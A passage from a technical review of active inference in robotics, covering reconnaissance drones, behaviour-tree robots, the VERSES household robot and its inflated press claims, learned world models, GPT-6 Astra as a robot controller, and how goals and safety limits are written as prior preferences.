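A drone that watches an area has a different mapping problem, because what it has seen goes out of date. Schubert, Kamrani and Gustavi of the Swedish Defence Research Agency simulated such a drone in *Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (2025). They suggest using this kind of surveillance to guard military sites and spot drowning swimmers.

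The drone's map is a grid. Each cell has one number for the evidence that it contains a target and another for the evidence that it is empty. The two add up to at most 1, and the remainder represents ignorance. As time passes, evidence of a target spreads to neighbouring cells. If a lone cell has a value of 0.7, then after one step it and its eight neighbours each have about 0.08. Evidence of emptiness shrinks, because a cell keeps it only if all its neighbours have some too. An area the drone has checked therefore becomes uncertain again from the edges inward.

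For every cell within its 100 m sensor range, the drone calculates

F = KL[map's belief || belief updated by the latest reading] − ln p(reading)

and flies 50 m towards the cell with the lowest value. This is a variational free energy, so it gives no credit for what the drone would learn by going somewhere. A low value means that the map and the reading agree, so one might expect the drone to prefer familiar ground.

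In a 500-second simulation with four stationary and three moving targets, the drone first visited three targets along a pre-programmed route, then alternated between following targets and searching. Schubert and colleagues consider this balance promising but have not yet measured it or compared it with even a simple search pattern, so it is unclear whether the free energy rule produced the balance or whether another rule using the same map would do as well.

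The simulation was also easy, because the sensor detected every target in range and never reported one that wasn't there. The researchers wanted every part of the area to be observed at least once within a set time, but the score doesn't include that time limit. A drone watching for swimmers would need the limit as a separate rule.

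## Joining task plans to whole-body movement

A robot that can find its way around a home still has to combine driving with reaching, gripping and opening doors. In one simulated household task, the robot must tidy away five objects, using four *skills*, or packaged movements, for each: drive to it, pick it up, drive to its destination and put it down. The whole task takes 20 skills in a row, and each can involve hundreds of motor commands.

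A robot with five skills has about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 skills, far too many to score. But if it has a chain of subgoals, each only one skill away from the last, it can choose among the five skills separately at each of the 20 steps, which takes just 100 comparisons. *Hierarchical active inference* reduces the search in this way by stacking generative models that work on different time scales.

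The action chosen at one level becomes the prior preference of the level below. Suppose the top level selects "pick up the bowl". The next level has a strong preference for holding the bowl, and it selects a direction of approach. This gives the motor controller a preferred hand position, say 10 cm above the bowl, and the controller moves the joints until the hand is there. The higher levels receive the result of the grasp as an observation, so they can choose again if the grasp failed.

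### Behaviour trees with gaps for inference

Many robots follow a *behaviour tree*, a branching diagram whose leaves are conditions to check and actions to carry out. At regular intervals, the program passes a signal called a tick from the root to the leaves, and each node it reaches returns "success", "failure" or "running". A *sequence* node runs its children from left to right and stops if one fails. A *fallback* node moves on to its next child only if the previous one failed. These trees are easy to read, but the programmer must foresee every problem and write a fallback for it.

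*Active Inference and Behavior Trees for Reactive Action Planning and Execution* (Pezzato, Hernández Corbato and colleagues, 2020) replaces some of the actions in a behavior tree with *prior nodes*. A prior node names a state to reach, such as "holding the product", and leaves the choice of action to active inference. The designer specifies in advance the order of the subgoals, the available skills, and each skill's preconditions and effects. While operating, the robot infers the current state and picks the skill.

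For example, the transition table might give the driving skill a 90% chance of reaching the shelf from elsewhere. If the robot is only 8% confident that it is already at the shelf, driving would raise that to about 90%, while idling would leave it unchanged. Driving therefore has the lower expected free energy.

The robot then checks the chosen skill's preconditions. If one doesn't hold, the robot adds it to its preferences with a weight of 2, compared with 1 for the subgoals in the tree, and chooses again. Suppose it has brought a product to a table and finds a box in the way:

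1. It selects "place", which requires a free spot, so a free spot becomes a preference with weight 2.
2. It selects "push", which requires an empty gripper, so an empty gripper also gets weight 2. This outweighs the tree's preference for holding the product.
3. It puts the product on a tray on its own body and pushes the box away.
4. The extra preferences disappear, and the robot picks the product up again and places it.

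Nobody had to program this detour, which is convenient in a shop. But the only precondition for pushing is an empty gripper, so if a cup of hot coffee stood in the way instead of a box, nothing in the model would make the robot less likely to push it.

The researchers simulated this task on a wheeled base with a Panda arm. The product could start out of reach, the table could be occupied, and outside events could help or hinder the robot. They then used the same tree on a real TIAGo, a mobile robot with one arm, to stock a shelf in a mock-up store, changing only the object and the locations. The paper demonstrates the behaviour through worked examples and a video, but doesn't count successes over repeated runs. Their tree needs six nodes, while a conventional tree with the same reactions would need 27. This is a reduction of 78%, although the paper gives 88%. The designer still has to write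 the skill models, but only once for all tasks.

Pezzato and colleagues also prove that the robot will reach its subgoal under certain conditions. The listed preconditions and effects must be correct, and every skill must succeed in finite time. The search must arrive at a skill that the robot can carry out immediately, and the effects of the other skills in the chain must together supply what the last one needs. This final condition ignores order, so it allows a skill to undo the work of an earlier one, which could leave the robot repeating the same skills without reaching the subgoal. The proof also doesn't show that the robot will avoid harm on the way.

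The paper relies on the behavior tree for safety. A designer can put a check, such as sufficient battery charge, to the left of a task in a sequence, so that the robot has to pass the check before starting the task. Pezzato and colleagues argue that an alternative method, which grows the whole tree at run time from a single goal, leaves no fixed place for such a check. In the software they used, only a *reactive* sequence starts again from the left at every tick, while an ordinary sequence keeps running its current child without returning to earlier ones. A check for a nearby person would therefore have to be in a reactive sequence to interrupt a movement already under way.

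None of this depends much on active inference. The paper notes that another probabilistic search method could fill the gaps in the tree. A language model can also make the high-level choices. Le Fil Robotique's *BT-Agent* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with an onboard 9-billion-parameter language model that selects skills written as behaviour trees. The skills check their own conditions and report failures to the model. In tests, a local controller could interrupt the robot's navigation without waiting for the language model.

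### The VERSES household robot

In the tree, a skill such as "pick" is a single block, and other software controls its movements. In *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025) used active inference for the movements too. The team, at the Vancouver-based company VERSES, included two of the researchers behind the earlier hierarchical navigation work. Their simulated robot, a Fetch, has a wheeled base, an arm with seven joints and a gripper.

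The top level is a small POMDP. It tracks whether the robot is at the pick-up point, the destination or somewhere else, and whether the object is in the gripper or at one of the locations. It uses this to select one of five skills: move, pick, place, pick from a drawer, or pick from a fridge. If an object falls off a table, the top level's belief about the object changes, and "pick" becomes the best choice again.

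A second model handles failed grasps and placements by switching to another approach direction from a set of possible ones. The behaviour tree system, by contrast, tried alternatives in a fixed order, and its designers left making a skill less attractive after repeated failures for future work.

To avoid obstacles, the robot builds a 3D map with a method called *variational Bayes Gaussian splatting*. The map consists of many soft, coloured blobs, each a Gaussian distribution over three position coordinates and three colour coordinates. The robot updates its beliefs about the blobs with each new depth image, without storing earlier images. The map shows which space is free and which is occupied, for instance by the walls of a fridge around the arm.

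The lowest level controls the whole body. For each link of the arm, the controller has one belief about the joint angle and another about the link's position in the room, and prediction errors pass between neighbouring links. The new feature is that errors from the arm also reach the wheels. In simplified form, the correction to the wheels is proportional to

κ_base × (base error) + κ_arm × (arm error)

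where the two κ values are weights that the designer sets by hand.

Suppose the hand is 1.2 m short of a bowl and the arm can extend by only 0.5 m. If κ_arm is zero, the base stays put and the hand stops 0.7 m short. If κ_arm instead makes the base move half as fast as the arm extends, the arm is fully stretched after the base has moved 0.25 m. The base then drives the remaining 0.45 m, so the robot doesn't need to calculate separately where to park.

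The same mechanism could be dangerous near people. If someone held the arm still, the remaining error would make the wheels drive towards the bowl, just as it does when the arm is fully stretched. A rule that stops the arm on contact would therefore have to stop the base as well. Like the early single-arm controllers, this one has an estimate biased towards the goal, and the term that repels the robot from obstacles uses that estimate.

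### Results on the Habitat benchmark

Meta developed Habitat, a simulator of furnished apartments. The Habitat benchmark has three tasks. TidyHouse involves five objects. In PrepareGroceries, the robot takes two items out of an open fridge and puts another one in. In SetTable, it fetches a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge.

The main baseline is from Gu, Chaplot and colleagues' *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022). They trained a neural network for each skill by reinforcement learning and ran the skills in a fixed order. The table gives success rates for complete tasks. The last two columns show the success rate for each stage, such as one pick or one placement, that would produce these results if all stages were equally hard and independent.

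| Task | Stages | VERSES | Learned baseline | Per stage, VERSES | Per stage, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TidyHouse | 10 | 72.5% | 71% | 97% | 97% |
| PrepareGroceries | 6 | 77% | 64% | 96% | 93% |
| SetTable | 8 | 50% | 29% | 92% | 86% |
| Average | | 66.5% | 54.7% | | |

On TidyHouse, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The VERSES system is clearly ahead on SetTable, but there it had the advantage of getting the state of doors and drawers from the simulator, whereas the baseline worked from depth images. The skill descriptions suggest another advantage. The VERSES robot closes the drawer as soon as it has the bowl, while the baseline drives to the table, puts the bowl down and comes back to close the drawer.

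The two systems also reached this level differently. Gu and colleagues trained each of seven skills for 100 million steps, using 6,400 practice episodes per task. The VERSES team tuned its skills by hand over a few episodes. This approach needs much less data, but it relies on engineers' knowledge of how to do things like open a fridge. In PrepareGroceries and SetTable, the VERSES system, with its fairly simple explicit model, did better than the extensively trained one.

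The saving should matter most in unfamiliar apartments. The baseline averaged 71.2% in layouts it had trained on and 55.0% in a new one, and the VERSES paper appears to use the lower result. But the VERSES robot had the floor plan of every apartment and found its routes with A*, a standard algorithm for the shortest path on a known map. The baseline robot knew its own position and its target's, but had to find a way between them with a depth camera. Part of the gap between the two robots' results may therefore come from the floor plan. The baseline also had privileged information, since a perfect task planner supplied its order of skills.

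It is also unclear how much active inference contributed. VERSES's *Why Learn if You Can Infer* suggests that retries may explain the difference, because a fixed plan cannot go back for a fallen object. Switching the retries off or adding them to the baseline could test this, but the paper reports neither experiment. The company's article does add a classical planning system with perfect knowledge of the scene. That system did worse than VERSES's on the first two tasks, and VERSES considered it unsuitable for SetTable.

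Simulation makes all these numbers higher than they would be in a real kitchen. When the gripper closes, the nearest object within 15 cm snaps into it, so the robot never has to work out how to hold a bowl. The simulator moves the base directly, without the wheel slip that affected the navigation robots. The robot also receives a signal showing whether it is holding something, which makes a failed grasp easy to detect. The benchmark scores only whether objects, doors and drawers end up where they should, so a robot could knock into furniture and still succeed.

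The baseline was three years old when the VERSES paper came out. Beating it doesn't show how the system compares with newer learning-based robots, including those that use vision-language-action models.

### The company's claims

VERSES described the work in much stronger terms than its researchers did. In a press release of 14 August, VERSES (2025) announced that its system "needs no training", adapts by exploring its surroundings and has solved the problem of adaptability. The first claim is defensible if "training" means only practice on data, but it omits the tuning done by hand. The second contradicts the paper, which used a known floor plan and left exploration to future work. The third goes far beyond the evidence from three tasks in a static simulation, one of which the robot failed half the time.

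The release also gives the baseline's training as 1.3 billion steps, although seven skills at 100 million steps each would total only 700 million. The larger figure is probably right, because Gu and colleagues trained the skills separately for each task. They trained three skills for each of the first two tasks and seven for SetTable, which makes 13 skills and 1.3 billion steps.

VERSES's blog post *Real World Intelligence* gives success rates of 76%, 83% and 56% for the three tasks, each higher than in the paper, but keeps the paper's overall average of 66.5%. The blog's three figures average 71.7%. Its headline claim of "up to 93% better performance" compares 56% with the baseline's 29% on SetTable. The paper's figure of 50% for that task would make the improvement 72%, or 21 percentage points.

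Trade press coverage added little scrutiny. The Robot Report's *VERSES multi-agent robotics model works without pre-training* (2025) attributed the claims to the company but did not mention the floor plan or the tuning. It did report that the company had quarterly revenue of $115,939 and $3.2 million in cash.

VERSES lists the Habitat paper on its research page but no follow-up on a physical robot. The company now looks unlikely to produce one, because it announced in June that it was discontinuing its AI operations (VERSES, 2026).

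### Fixed skills and repeated attempts

Each VERSES skill is a fixed sequence of goals for the controller. To take something from a drawer, the robot reaches for the handle, pulls in a straight line, picks up the object, returns to the handle and pushes. Someone who has watched this once knows what comes next, and an engineer can test the five skills one at a time. The space the robot moves through is less predictable, because the arm bends around obstacles and the base follows the arm. The same skill can sweep through different parts of a kitchen on different days.

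Retries make success more likely and the robot's timing less predictable. If each attempt works 80% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of success is 96% with two attempts and 99.2% with three. But attempts often fail for a shared reason. If the robot is wrong about where a glass is, approaching from a different side doesn't help, and each attempt could knock the glass over.

A person may also see the first failure and reach in to help, just as the arm tries again from their side. Because the approach directions form a fixed set, a designer can have the robot check each one for people and signal which it will use. The designer can also limit the number of attempts. A behaviour tree can easily include a final fallback in which the robot backs away and calls someone after the last attempt fails.

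## Planning with learned world models

The VERSES robot planned with a short list of facts, such as whether an object was in its gripper, and engineers wrote the tables that linked those facts to its skills. Nobody can write such a table for camera images, because a table of observation probabilities needs an entry for every possible observation. Even a small colour image of 64 by 80 pixels consists of 15,360 numbers between 0 and 255, so the number of possible images has about 37,000 digits.

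Murata (2026), in *Deep Active Inference for Real-World Robotic Systems*, describes active inference with a hand-written generative model as limited to toy problems such as a T-shaped maze. Murata's group at Keio University in Japan instead trains neural networks to serve as the generative model, an approach called *deep active inference*.

### Training on images and imagining new ones

A common choice is the *recurrent state-space model* (RSSM), which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019 for reinforcement learning. Its hidden state consists of a memory, d, which follows from the previous state and the last action, and a random part, s, which covers what the memory leaves open. Three networks work with them:

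- The prior, p(s|d), predicts s before the new image arrives.
- The posterior, q(s|d, o), estimates s from the memory and the image o.
- The decoder, p(o|d, s), redraws the image from the hidden state.

Training needs only recorded images and motor commands, with no labels for the objects. For each recorded step, the program calculates the variational free energy

F = KL[q(s|d, o) || p(s|d)] − E_q[ln p(o|d, s)]

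and adjusts the weights of all the networks to lower it. The accuracy term makes the hidden state retain enough information to redraw the image. The divergence trains the prior to predict, without the image, what the posterior would conclude from it. Planning depends on this, because the robot has no images of the future.

The robot evaluates a candidate sequence of actions by running the model forward using only the prior, which researchers call *imagination*. At each step, the decoder predicts the camera image, and the robot compares it with an image of the goal. The robot also feeds the predicted image to the posterior network as if it were real and measures how far the belief moves from the prior. The epistemic value is the average of this distance over many samples. For a robot that could be in either of two corridors, turning around has a high epistemic value if it would reveal a differently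 coloured stool in each, and none if it would reveal identical black chairs in both.

Training on reconstruction favours large structures such as the background, according to Murata's slides, and this weakness matters for safety. A hand that covers 8 by 8 pixels takes up 1.25% of a 64-by-80 image, so a model can leave it out and still redraw the image almost perfectly. The group therefore added a *contrastive* term, which rewards the model for matching each hidden state to its own image among several. In a simulated task with a ball on a string and a cup, the model then also responded to the string.

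Another line of work began with Jun Tani's robots, which used layered predictive networks. In 2019, Ahmadi and Tani published the PV-RNN, a recurrent network inspired by predictive coding that also minimises variational free energy. An RSSM estimates its hidden state in one pass through the posterior network, whereas a PV-RNN sends prediction errors back through recent time steps and revises its hidden states over many rounds. This takes longer but lets new evidence change the interpretation of earlier events. The Keio models combine the two lines of work by building an RSSM with layers that change at different speeds, an idea that Yamashita and Tani tried on a humanoid robot in 2008.

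### Finding the way among identical chairs

The navigation system in *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (October 2025) ran on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The room measured 4.7 by 6.3 m and had black desk chairs along three walls, so one camera view could match several places. The researchers drove the robot by remote control and recorded 30,000 steps, or 100 minutes.

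The memory in the world model's fast layer moves a quarter of the way towards its new value at each step. The slow layer's memory moves only 1/64 of the way, so it can retain the layout of the room while the view changes. In a test of predicting 200 steps ahead without seeing any images, the model, which has about 165,000 parameters, did better than a single-speed RSSM more than five times its size.

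A *diffusion policy* (a policy in the robot-learning sense) generates candidate actions. Its network starts with random numbers and removes noise in steps until a plausible series of motor commands remains. The robot generates eight series of 64 commands, predicts the result of each series, and carries out the first 32 commands of the one with the lowest expected free energy.

The researchers gave the robot a photograph of the goal and ran 36 trials. In half of them, the robot started facing the identical chairs, so it had to look around to find out where it was. The researchers compared their method with a version that scored only progress towards the goal, and with two existing navigation networks, FlowNav and NoMaD.

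| Method | Success, all trials | Success, start unclear | Success, start clear | Collisions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 75% | 78% | 72% | 0.81 |
| Goal term only | 53% | 28% | 78% | 1.00 |
| FlowNav | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.31 |
| NoMaD | 8% | 6% | 11% | 2.86 |

The comparison with the goal-only version is the most informative because only the information term differed. When the robot needed to look around, the term nearly tripled its success rate. When the robot already had enough information, the term brought no benefit, and the robot had 0.83 collisions per trial with it compared with 0.33 without it.

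The results for FlowNav and NoMaD are weaker evidence about active inference, because both ran with their published weights, whereas the Keio world model had been trained on this room. However, FlowNav and NoMaD were given maps built from expert drives to each goal, and the Keio system had no such maps.

As with the Ghent robot, the researchers set the balance between exploring and heading for the goal by hand. The weight of the goal term depends on n, the number of decisions so far:

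weight = 0.08 + 2.92 / (1 + exp(−0.6(n − 10)))

This rises from 0.09 at the start to 3.0 after 20 decisions, whether or not the robot has worked out where it is. The epistemic value alone might not have been a good guide. For the same half-turn, it averaged 13.3 when the starting view was ambiguous and 12.5 when it was distinctive, so most of it did not depend on whether the robot was lost.

The robot also performed poorly when the researchers added stools to the room and changed the colours of others, with success falling to 37.5% and collisions rising to 1.56 per trial. Each decision took about 5 seconds to compute on a desktop graphics card and covered roughly 3 seconds of driving. If someone stepped in front of the robot during those 3 seconds, its plan would not change until the next decision.

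### Planning with whole movements

Predicting the result of every motor command is slow, and each prediction can add an error. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, by Fujii and Murata, addresses both problems by planning with *abstract actions*, each covering about ten seconds of movement, such as moving a ball from a dish to a pan.

The robot was an arm with five joints and a gripper, in front of a dish, a pot with a lid, and a pan. People guided it through pairs of movements chosen from eight kinds, with five demonstrations of each valid pair. The system then worked in three steps:

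1. An *action model* compresses 50 motor commands into the sum of two codes. It picks each code from a learned set of eight, which gives 64 possible abstract actions.
2. An *abstract world model* takes the current hidden state and one abstract action, and predicts the slow part of the hidden state 50 steps later in a single jump.
3. The robot scores all 64 predictions by expected free energy, picks the best and converts it back into motor commands.

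Scoring all the candidates took 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 when the model predicted the 50 steps one by one. The time saved hardly matters on this robot, since each movement lasts ten seconds. It would matter more for longer plans, because two movements in a row already give 4,096 combinations.

The jump also made the robot more successful. Over 164 trials of moving balls and the lid, the full system succeeded in 70.7%, compared with 37.2% without the abstract world model and 51.2% with only one timescale. A diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations succeeded in 24.4%. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with more varied human data, the two systems had similar totals, 37.5% and 34.8%. The Keio system was far better at moving a slider but never switched the light bulb on or off, which the diffusion policy did in about half of its attempts.

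Most of the Keio robot's failures came from false predictions. In one case the model predicted a red ball on the dish and another in the pan, although the scene contained only a blue ball. In others the robot closed its gripper without grasping the ball, then still made the movements for placing it, because the model had predicted that the attempt would succeed.

Planning makes a learned world model's errors more likely to affect behaviour, because the robot picks the action with the best predicted result. Suppose a robot compares 64 actions, 63 of which are useless, and the model has an independent 2% chance of wrongly predicting success for each useless action. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.98^63, or 72%. The robot will choose a useless action if its predicted result is better than the right action's. The same would apply to dangerous plans that the model wrongly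 predicts to be safe.

Fujii and Murata also tested exploration, but less thoroughly. The blue ball was in the pan, and the closed pot might have contained a red one. Moving the blue ball to its goal scored better than lifting the lid at a preference precision of 100, but worse at 0.0001. One can calculate from the published scores that the ranking reverses at a precision of about 0.0015. The researchers chose the precision by hand, compared only these two actions, and didn't test whether looking into the pot helped the robot finish a task.

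### Learning from scratch

Both Keio robots learned from recordings of people operating them. The simulated agent in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) had no such recordings. It started with randomly initialized networks and had to gather its own data. It knew the reward function and received a few measurements of the system it controlled, but no camera images.

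The agent needs to estimate how much each action would teach it about its own model. Nuijten and de Vries made this calculation exact by treating only the last layer of each network as uncertain. If φ stands for the features that the network computes from the current state and action, the information gain about how one state variable changes is

½ ln(1 + φᵀSφ)

The matrix S shrinks in directions that the data already cover. If a single feature always equals 1 and S starts at 1, the first visit yields 0.35 nats of information. After 99 visits, S is 0.01 and another visit yields only 0.005 nats.

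The agent had to solve four standard test problems: swing a pendulum upright, drive a car out of a valley, swing up a two-link pendulum (the acrobot), and move a cart so that its pole swung upright. The reward changed only near the goal, so it gave the agent no guidance at first. The agent planned by gradient descent on its future actions.

The paper, published in November 2026, compares it with three methods from reinforcement learning. PETS samples many action sequences and uses an ensemble of networks to predict their rewards. MBPO uses a learned model to generate practice data for a policy network. SAC trains a policy network without a model. The table shows the share of time each agent spent at the goal in its tenth episode, averaged over ten runs.

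| Problem | EFE agent | No information terms | PETS | PETS with tuned bonus | MBPO | SAC | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 23% | 0% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 21% | 0% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 3% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 42% | 30% | 8% | 5% |

Without the information terms, the same agent did worse than random actions on three problems. The goal lay beyond its planning horizon, so every plan it evaluated scored equally well and it stayed near its starting point. The cart-pole was the exception because random movement often swings the light pole upright, so the agent reached the goal by chance.

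This is stronger evidence for the information terms than for active inference as a rival to reinforcement learning. Adding an exploration bonus to PETS closed part of the gap on three problems, although the researchers had to choose its weight separately for each, while the EFE agent used one setting throughout. On the mountain car, the EFE agent's lead is small, and random actions do almost as well as either method. Ten episodes are only 3,000 to 5,000 steps, and Nuijten and de Vries did not expect SAC to solve the problems that quickly.

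Learning this way would be risky on a real machine. To gather information about the pendulum, the agent sought out high speeds it had not yet experienced. A robot arm that did the same would make its fastest and least familiar movements early on, when its predictions were least accurate.

The model also handled contact badly. With walls close to the cart, no method succeeded in any of six runs, because the smooth model could not represent an abrupt collision. The steps at the wall made up 18% of the data but caused 62% of the error in the cart's predicted speed. After an unexpected impact, the agent could keep using the old model for up to 100 steps, until its next round of training.

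### When an obstacle fades from the imagined future

A robot could use its world model as a safety check by rejecting any plan that leads to an imagined collision. This works only if the obstacle is still there in the imagined future. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (November 2026), Kwon, Delavari and colleagues measured whether obstacles remained in imagined futures.

Researchers trained a recurrent state-space model (RSSM) on 96,000 frames of expert driving in CARLA, a driving simulator, along with a small classifier that detects an obstacle from the model's hidden state. They tested the classifier on 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. When the hidden state included the current image, the classifier scored the obstacle sequence higher in 85% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 79% after one imagined step and 71% after 15.

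A practical check needs a threshold. If the classifier's scores for clear and obstructed roads follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raises a false alarm for 5% of clear roads would catch about 43% of obstacles from the current state, but only about 19% from a state imagined fifteen steps ahead.

The planner's uncertainty measure failed to warn of obstacles. It was based on disagreement among five networks that predicted the next state, and it separated roads with obstacles from clear ones 52% of the time, which is close to chance. All five networks had learned to drop the obstacle from their predictions in the same way, so their predictions matched. An information term based on this disagreement therefore wouldn't lead the car to check the road again.

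In the driving tests, the car avoided all 28 obstacles when the simulator supplied their coordinates. On one route, Kwon and colleagues removed every mechanism that used the coordinates, and the car avoided none of the nine obstacles. Sharper images and depth data did not help, and neither did changing the preferences. The original preferences, which the researchers had derived from expert driving, clearly needed changing because they made scenes with obstacles more desirable than clear ones.

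The study used a single trained model, and the classifier had learned only from states that included a real image. The classifier's decline could therefore partly reflect unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information. Kwon and colleagues reply that a mismatch between these inputs and the training data would worsen the decline with every step only if the mismatch itself grew. They suggest retraining the classifier on imagined states to settle the question.

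A plan can still be unsafe even if the world model predicts no collisions. The robot also needs to check the plan against obstacles that its sensors detect now, and to store those obstacles outside the world model so that they are not lost if the model's predictions omit them.

### Robots that search without expected free energy

In slides from March 2026, Murata criticised vision-language-action models (VLAs) for being unable to explore and for repeating the same failed action without updating any belief. Two later studies show that VLAs can learn to search without calculating expected free energy.

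*ActiveArena* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) tested four of these systems in September on eight real tasks. The robot had to open containers or move things aside to find an object, then find a basket and put the object in it. π0.5, a VLA that sees only the current images, had an average success rate of 23.8%. The paper's own model, which also receives up to 12 earlier images, averaged 55.6%. π0.5 never succeeded at the hardest task listed, finding an XL T-shirt, while the memory-based model succeeded 40% of the time.

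In simulated tests on 35 tasks, the model with memory succeeded 63% of the time in familiar scenes and 48% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 27% and 6% without memory. The simplest way to fill the memory worked best, which was to store one image after every short series of actions rather than only when the robot moved or started a new subtask. In about 90% of the failures that remained with memory, all the relevant objects were in view at the end, so the model had found what it needed but then decided or acted wrongly.

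In *ActiveScale*, Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2026) used human head movements to teach a robot where to look. They trained a version of π0.5 on more than 1,000 hours of first-person video and robot data, then on demonstrations with a robot that carries its camera on a third arm. On five real tasks, such as taking a bottle out of a backpack, their model succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 30% for π0.5. Adding past images alone gave mixed results, but the images helped more consistently when the model also learned to work out where the camera had been for each one.

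The two studies show that memory and good demonstrations can produce useful searching, but neither included a robot that plans with expected free energy, so they don't show which approach searches better. An information term might help where no demonstration applies, but the Keio robot's 37.5% result among unfamiliar stools gives little support for that so far. Mainstream systems handle a much wider range of tasks than the Keio systems, each of which learned one room or one tabletop. But the Keio systems need far less data and predict the result of an action before carrying it out.

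### A general-purpose model as the controller

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots, although it was not built specifically for them. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (October 2026) tested it on 12 benchmarks without changing its weights. Before each task, the model studied the available demonstrations and wrote notes and small programs. It then had up to ten times the usual number of steps, so it could notice mistakes and try again.

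Under these conditions it reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark of tabletop manipulation, and 87.3% on DexJoCo, which requires skilled use of a robotic hand. The extra steps roughly tripled its success on RoboDojo. In trials with eight configurations of real robots, it also moved the camera to get the view it needed for its next action. The epistemic term is meant to produce this behaviour, but this model does not calculate one.

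The report found that real robots could not simply take more steps to succeed more often, because of safety, mechanical limits and the need to act in time. The model often failed to detect whether an action had worked, and could not reliably recover from a serious or irreversible mistake. In a test that imitated household requests, it could fail to keep track of changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open.

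Speed is another obstacle. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the Galbot Team, describes a 30-second simulated run in which the model controlled a robot's locomotion. The run required 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each, or nearly 2.8 hours in total. The simulator paused during each call, but people walking past a real robot would keep moving while it waited for the model.

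Both groups therefore also combined Astra with faster controllers. The Galbot Team let Astra correct π0.5's targets and prepare contact with an object, and the combination succeeded in 48% of trials on part of RoboDojo. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) summarises similar findings from RoboDojo, where Astra was good at understanding what a task required but weaker at precise control. This division of labour resembles the hierarchies of active inference.

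### What becomes harder to read and correct

Learned models are harder for engineers to correct than models with hand-written states. If engineers discover that a camera is right only 70% of the time, they can change one number in a hand-written model's table. In a learned model, the same information is spread over thousands of weights, so they have to collect data and retrain, which can also change the robot's behaviour in situations it used to handle well.

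Learned world models also leave designers without stable variables for writing safety rules. A designer can easily write "do not drive while the gripper is holding a knife" if the model has a variable for what the gripper holds. The numbers in a learned hidden state have no assigned meaning, which is why Nuijten and de Vries put preferences only on observations. Their agent also retrains every 100 steps, and each retraining can change what the numbers represent. A safety rule written for the old numbers could fail without warning.

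Researchers can recover part of the meaning afterwards. When the Keio robot drove a loop around its room, the slow part of its hidden state also traced a closed loop, so it had learned to represent position without position labels. Decoded pictures can expose mistakes such as the impossible red balls. But before the navigation robot scored its pictures, another network turned them into features meant to reflect distance from the goal, and those features sometimes misrepresented the distance. An engineer could therefore look at an accurate imagined picture and still not see why the robot chose the wrong way.

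## Setting goals and safety limits

A designer has to tell a robot which outcomes to aim for and which to avoid, however the robot gets its model. In active inference, the designer can write both into the same prior preference. This is convenient, but it lets the robot accept a higher risk of collision in exchange for a faster trip.

### Writing a goal as probabilities

Suppose the designer of a delivery robot sets preferred probabilities of 0.9 for arriving on time, 0.099 for arriving late and 0.001 for colliding. These probabilities represent how much the designer wants each outcome, not how often it will happen. The penalty for an outcome with preferred probability p is −ln p, which gives 0.11 for arriving on time, 2.31 for arriving late and 6.91 for colliding.

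Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, conclude that specifying preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". A designer can therefore make the same mistakes with preferences as with rewards. If the preferences leave out spilled coffee, the robot has no reason to avoid spilling it. If "collision" means a signal from the front bumper, hitting somebody with the robot's side carries no penalty.

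Preferences differ from rewards in planners that use the risk term, which measures the mismatch between predicted and preferred outcomes. Suppose the preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to arriving on time, 0.099 to arriving late and 0.001 to colliding. A plan that is certain to arrive on time has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. A plan that arrives late on 99 trips in a thousand and collides on one has a risk of zero, because it matches the preferences exactly. If the two plans are equal in ambiguity, the planner picks the one with collisions. A robot that maximised a reward of ln p, where p is the preferred probability of each outcome, would pick the plan that always arrives on time.

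### Soft, hard and shaped goals

Torresan and colleagues tested four ways of specifying the same goal. Simulated agents had to cross a grid of nine tiles from corner to corner in four moves, without knowing at first where each move would take them. A hard preference put almost all the probability on one tile, while a soft one also gave some to nearby tiles. Each type was tested with and without *goal shaping*, which changed the preferred tile at every time step to mark out a route. Without goal shaping, the preferred tile was always the final one. Ten agents of each kind played 200 episodes.

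With hard, shaped goals, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft, shaped goals took longer to learn and still failed occasionally afterwards. Without shaping, the success rate fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. Among the agents without shaping, those with soft goals did slightly better, spending 15% of the time on the final tile compared with 14.2% for those with hard goals. The maximum possible was 20%.

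Shaped agents learned less about the grid because they kept to one route, while the other agents eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the other agents might therefore cope better with a blocked path, but they did not test this. A shaped goal also specifies where the robot should be at each time step. If a person delays the robot, the preferred position keeps advancing, so waiting makes the robot's score worse.

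The unshaped agents sometimes rated sequences of moves that missed the target above ones that reached it. Suppose the preference is 0.92 for the target and 0.01 for each of the other eight tiles. A familiar four-step route to the target has a risk of 4.6 on each of the first three tiles and 0.08 on the last, or 13.9 in total. If the agent has no idea where an untried four-step sequence leads, it spreads its prediction evenly over the nine tiles, and the risk is 1.9 per step, or 7.6 in total. Not knowing where a sequence leads can therefore improve its rating.

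Torresan and colleagues describe this as an extra drive to explore, which softer goals reduce. Their agents still did fairly well because they chose the action with the most support across all sequences, not the first action of the best-rated sequence. A robot beside an unfamiliar staircase would need better protection than this way of choosing actions provides.

### Why a preference is not a limit

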